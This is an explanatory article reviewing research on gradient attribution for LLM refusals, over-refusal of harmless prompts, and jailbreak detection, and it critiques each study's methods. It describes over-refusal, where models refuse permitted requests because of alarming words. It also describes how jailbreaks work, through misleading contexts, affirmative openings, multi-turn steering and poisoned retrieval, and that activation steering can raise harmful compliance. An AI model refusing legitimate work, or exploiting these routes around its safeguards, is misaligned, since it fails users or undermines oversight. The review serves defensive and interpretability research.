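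## Can gradient attribution explain refusals and jailbreak prompts?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but models sometimes refuse harmless ones too, an error known as over-refusal. A jailbreak prompt uses special wording or a misleading context to get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Gradient scores can suggest which words led the model to refuse or answer, but the studies so far give little reason to trust a score without also changing the word and running the model again.

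### Turning a refusal into a number

Most studies take the attribution target from the start of the response. The target can be the log-probability of a typical opening, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", or the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Okay", which explains the choice between those two words.

Both targets can change when the chance of a refusal stays the same. Suppose a response can begin in three ways, two of which lead to a refusal, and adding a word to the prompt changes their probabilities:

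| | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Okay" | "Sorry" minus "Okay" (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.79 |
| With the word | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

The model refuses 90% of the time in both cases, but the logit difference and the log-probability of "Sorry" both fall by 1.10. This would make the added word seem to work against refusal, although it only changed the refusal's wording. A target that adds up the probabilities of all known refusal openings avoids this error. Here, $\log[(p_{\text{Sorry}} + p_{\text{Unfortunately}})/p_{\text{Okay}}]$ is 2.20 in both rows. Some openings are ambiguous, though, since "I" can begin both "I'm sorry" and "I'd be glad to help".

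*EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals in two ways: by looking for typical openings and by having a GPT model classify the whole response. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods gave refusal rates of 65% and 66% on one set of harmless prompts, but 53% and 60% on a set of jailbreak prompts. Checking only the openings therefore works reasonably well for some prompts but misses a noticeable share of refusals for others.

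A model can also switch between refusing and answering partway through a response. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) classifies unclear cases as partial refusals, including responses that first decline and then answer. Of DeepSeek-Coder's responses to harmless prompts, 8.3% were partial refusals and 12.8% were full refusals.

The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that two such models began most responses to harmful requests with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. A first-token target therefore can't explain those refusals. Using the final answer as the target solves this, but the model's own reasoning then receives much of the attribution that belongs to the prompt.

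### Trigger words in harmless requests

Yuan and colleagues wrote 340 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?", and 240 harmful ones for comparison. They marked the words in each prompt that might cause a refusal, then checked how well three attribution methods found those words on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was 0.82 for SHAP, 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for masking individual tokens.

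The marked words were people's guesses about what causes refusals, so these figures measure agreement with those guesses. Masking did worst even though it most directly measures the effect of removing a word, which suggests that the marked words weren't always the ones that influenced the model. A simple list of alarming words might also have scored well, but the study didn't test one. If the comparison covered only refusals, it used only about 29 prompts, because Llama 3.1 8B complied with 91.6% of the harmless prompts.

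The study computed IG with Captum's layer version because that version can score internal layers. It doesn't name the layer, baseline or target. If the layer was deep in the model, the score at the position of "strangle" could include the influence of earlier words.

Yuan and colleagues then used the words SHAP identified in three methods for reducing over-refusal. They told the model to ignore the words, had a language model rephrase the prompt without them, or reduced the model's attention to them. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model complied with, for two of the four models tested.

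| Method | Llama 2 13B, harmless | Llama 2 13B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.8 | 28.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Ignore the words | 92.1 | 30.5 | 93.0 | 71.0 |
| Rephrase the prompt | 97.5 | 32.0 | 98.7 | 70.0 |
| Reduce attention | 96.4 | 44.0 | 96.0 | 71.5 |

All three methods also increased compliance with harmful prompts on every model. This makes sense because the same words appear in harmless and harmful requests. For example, "strangle" is a misleading sign of harm in a question about Christmas lights, but a relevant one in a question about a person.

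The results don't show how much the attribution scores helped, because the study didn't test the same methods on randomly chosen words. Rephrasing a prompt to sound less alarming might work without the scores. The study also didn't use IG scores for mitigation.

EvoRefuse, a method by Wu, Li and colleagues, generates harmless prompts that models are likely to refuse. It repeatedly rewrites and combines prompts, favouring those that produce confident refusals. To find which tokens influenced Llama 3.1 8B's response, the researchers measured the length of the gradient at each token. In a request for the recipe of a "dangerous" party cake that could "explode" with flavour, those two words scored highest.

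They then replaced those words by hand with "bold" and "burst", and the model complied. It also complied when they changed "overpower" to "impress" in a question about spicy food, and "bomb" to "fail" in a question about a school test. These replacements are better evidence than the scores, because they show what the model does when the words change. But there are only a few examples, and the researchers don't report replacing low-scoring words for comparison.

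Across the whole dataset, words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" were often among the top three tokens in a prompt. Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that models rely on sensitive words as a shortcut and neglect the context. Some of EvoRefuse's rewriting rules are designed to add sensitive words, which weakens this conclusion. A word can appear often among the top tokens simply because it appears often in the prompts.

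In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate alarming language from actual danger. Each of their 600 test requests has a background sentence, which may or may not sound alarming, and a question, which may or may not be harmful. They used gradient times input to compare how much each part influenced the first six tokens of the response. Attribution was clearly higher for the question in only one version of Qwen2.5 7B, which they had fine-tuned on 4,000 examples that reason about the consequences of answering.

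The researchers see this focus on the question as a key reason their training succeeded. The trained model answered 17% of harmful requests with innocent backgrounds, down from 61% for the original model, but it also refused 53% of harmless requests with alarming backgrounds, up from 26%. Higher attribution to the question therefore accompanied more over-refusal, at least compared with the original model. The first six tokens may also play a different role in a model that has learned to begin by reasoning. Wu, Quan and colleagues describe their analyses as limited to surface-level correlations.

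### The first token of a reasoning model

Yang and colleagues used IG to study why reasoning models begin their responses to harmful requests with "Okay". For a reasoning model, they attributed the logit of "Okay" minus the logit of "Sorry" to the input tokens. For a model from the same family without reasoning training, they reversed the difference because that model tends to refuse immediately.

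They sorted the prompt's tokens into format tokens, such as "Write" and line breaks, and harmful tokens, such as "bomb". They then divided the highest format-token score by the highest harmful-token score, and recorded the rank of the first harmful token. The averages below are for prompts that the reasoning model eventually refused and prompts that it gave a harmful answer to.

| Model | Format ÷ harmful, refused | Format ÷ harmful, answered | Rank of first harmful token, refused | Rank of first harmful token, answered |
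|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 1.87 | 2.19 | 5.32 | 5.63 |
| Reasoning model | 3.28 | 3.50 | 4.38 | 3.72 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the format of the request drives the opening "Okay", while the model largely ignores the harmful subject at that point. The ratios fit this explanation, but format tokens also scored highest in the model that tends to refuse. If a high score for "Write" meant that a model was ignoring the harm, it would mean that the other model was also ignoring the harm when it refused.

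Reversing the target makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose that in one model, "Write" scores 2 and "bomb" scores −1 for "Okay" minus "Sorry". For "Sorry" minus "Okay", they score −2 and 1, so their order changes even though the model is the same. If Yang and colleagues ranked signed scores, part of the difference between the two models could come from this reversal. If they ranked absolute values, a high rank for "bomb" doesn't show whether it favoured "Okay" or "Sorry".

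The scores also do little to predict whether the model refuses or answers. In the reasoning model, the ratio was almost the same in both cases, and harmful tokens ranked slightly higher when the model answered.

Changing the first token of the response gave clearer evidence that the opening can affect whether a harmful request succeeds. When Yang and colleagues forced the response to begin with "Safety", the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 37% to 4% on the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 20% on the 7-billion-parameter model. The experiment did not identify which words in the prompt produced the usual "Okay".

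Yang and colleagues also applied EAP-IG, the circuit method described earlier, to pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find attention heads involved in refusal. The target was the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "I". They used 200 of these heads to derive a direction in the model's activations for each layer. Pushing the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's activations along these directions reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 45% to 21%, and pushing the opposite way raised it to 75%. The directions therefore affect refusal, but they report no results for directions derived from random heads or from a single gradient, so the experiment doesn't show that IG was necessary.

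### Detecting jailbreak prompts

Token Highlighter, a defence by Hu and colleagues, looks for the words that persuade a model to comply. As *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes it, the method starts from the idea that successful jailbreak prompts get the model to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". It scores each token by the length of a gradient:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_t) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y_a \mid x) \right\rVert_2,$$

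where $y_a$ is a fixed affirmative phrase and $x$ the prompt. It then multiplies the embeddings of the top-scored tokens by a number between 0 and 1 and runs the model on the altered prompt. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* reports that this step, called soft removal, effectively reduces jailbreaks while balancing the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

The score has no sign, so a word that makes "Sure" less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely. In a jailbreak prompt about explosives, the method might weaken the misleading story that made the model comply, or the word "bomb". Either change could prevent a harmful answer, but only the story would explain why the jailbreak worked. Soft removal also has a limited effect, because normalisation layers largely undo changes in an embedding's length.

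*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses the same score to search retrieved documents for answers an attacker planted. Attackers can also use such gradients to choose which words to change.

Other detectors use gradients to classify a whole prompt without explaining it word by word. Gradient Cuff, for example, flags a prompt if the length of a gradient exceeds a threshold. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested another gradient-based detector, GradSafe, on four kinds of jailbreak prompts and six models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco families. GradSafe's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random jailbreak prompt as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5.

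Chen and colleagues' own method doesn't need gradients. It adds a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant." to the prompt and checks how confident the model is in its first token, because jailbreak prompts tend to make it less confident. The method had a higher AUC than GradSafe in all 24 combinations of model and attack, sometimes by less than 0.01. It added 2 seconds to a test run of 394 seconds, while GradSafe added 11. But they used training data to choose a setting for the method, and an attack designed to evade it reduced its AUC to 0.48 on Vicuna 7B.

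Gradients can help detect jailbreak prompts, but they don't necessarily explain them well. A single score for the whole prompt can separate jailbreak prompts from other prompts even if the scores of individual words are wrong.

### A test on multi-turn failures

These methods did poorly in the most direct test of them on safety failures. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) studied conversations in which a user leads a model to an unsafe answer over several turns. To find which parts of a conversation mattered, they replaced a piece of the user's text with a neutral phrase, such as "the general topic being discussed", and replayed the conversation. The model wrote new replies, while the user's other messages stayed the same.

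Text counted as strong evidence if replacing it lowered the judge model's unsafe score by at least 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale, and as weak evidence if the score fell by 0.25 to 0.40. Text that changed the score by less than 0.15 when replaced served as an example of text that didn't matter.

The researchers compared two gradient methods with a probe, a separate model of about 400 million parameters they trained on labels from this procedure. They ran the gradient methods on the models that had given the unsafe answers, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. The target was the average log-probability of the tokens in the first unsafe response. IG used 32 steps and a baseline that replaced the user's words with zero vectors.

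The comparison covered 146 conversations, but each measure used only those with suitable labels. Span AUROC is the probability that a random character from the evidence scores higher than a random character from text that didn't matter. Turn top-1 is the share of conversations in which the top-ranked user message contained evidence. Turn average precision measures how highly the evidence messages rank overall.

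| Method | Span AUROC | Turn average precision | Turn top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 94.4 | 91.5 | 83.5 |
| Gradient times input | 51.7 | 83.1 | 71.6 |
| IG | 53.3 | 76.0 | 49.5 |

Both gradient methods scored close to the chance level of 50 within the labelled text. They did better at finding the right message, where gradient times input scored well above IG, but the study reports no chance level for these message-level measures.

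Subramanian and colleagues explain the gap by noting that gradients measure how the response's likelihood reacts to a small change, while their evidence labels come from replacing text and generating new replies. The two can disagree when an effect is spread over a phrase or when the output has levelled off. This plausibly explains the gap for gradient times input, but IG was designed to solve the problem of levelling off. A zero baseline can cause large errors at 32 steps, and the study doesn't report Delta.

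The model's earlier replies may explain more of the gap. In the replay, changing an early message can change every reply after it. The gradient methods keep those replies fixed, so they miss any influence a user's words had through the replies. These methods also explain the likelihood of one exact response, and a word can affect that response's wording without making it safer or less safe.

The character-level measure also penalizes methods that pick out single words. Suppose a 50-character phrase counts as evidence because of one 10-character word. A method that gives that word a high score and everything else zero finds the cause exactly, but its AUROC is only $0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.6$, or 60 on the table's scale. The probe was more likely to highlight whole phrases because it learned from labels that cover them.

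This advantage doesn't fully explain the probe's success. In another test, the researchers deleted the 15% of user words that the probe ranked highest, and 84% of unsafe final replies became safe, compared with about half after random deletion. They didn't run this test with the gradient methods, so it's unclear how well deleting the words those methods ranked highest would have worked.

The result is still strong evidence against using these two methods, with this target and baseline, to locate the cause of an unsafe answer within a long conversation. It doesn't rule out better results with a different baseline or a modified backward pass such as AttnLRP's. Because it concerns unsafe answers, it doesn't directly show how well the methods explain refusals.

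### Does a high score show that a word caused the refusal?

A high attribution score alone can't show that a word caused a refusal. The word may score highly because it affects how the model phrases the refusal, or because the model is sensitive to tiny changes in the word's embedding that no real edit would make. Checking this requires replacing the word and measuring how often the model still refuses.

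One replacement may not be enough. The cake prompt contains two alarming words, and Wu, Li and colleagues replaced both at once. Suppose they had tested every combination and found these refusal rates:

| Prompt | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| "dangerous" and "explode" | 90% |
| "bold" and "explode" | 85% |
| "dangerous" and "burst" | 85% |
| "bold" and "burst" | 5% |

Either word is enough to produce the effect, as with "superb" and "wonderful" in the earlier film review, so removing one word at a time would miss both. If the rates were different, one word might account for the whole effect.

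Each refusal rate also has to come from repeated runs. *EVOREFUSE* ran its attribution experiments at a temperature of 1.0, where the same prompt can get a refusal in one run and an answer in the next. Its examples list only one outcome for each version of a prompt, so they don't show how much the refusal rate changed.

Testing the scores requires replacing low-scoring words as well as high-scoring ones. In Subramanian and colleagues' study, random deletion made about half of the unsafe final replies safe, so a changed outcome after removing a high-scoring word is, on its own, weak evidence that the scores are informative. They are informative if replacing the highest-scoring words changes the outcome more often than replacing the same number of low-scoring words.

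The cause of a refusal can also lie outside the user's message. For their attribution experiments, Wu, Li and colleagues added a system prompt that told the model to refuse unsafe instructions, because this produced more refusals. The word "dangerous" may have triggered a refusal only in combination with that instruction. Running the same request without the system prompt can reveal this, even though scores for the user's words alone can't.
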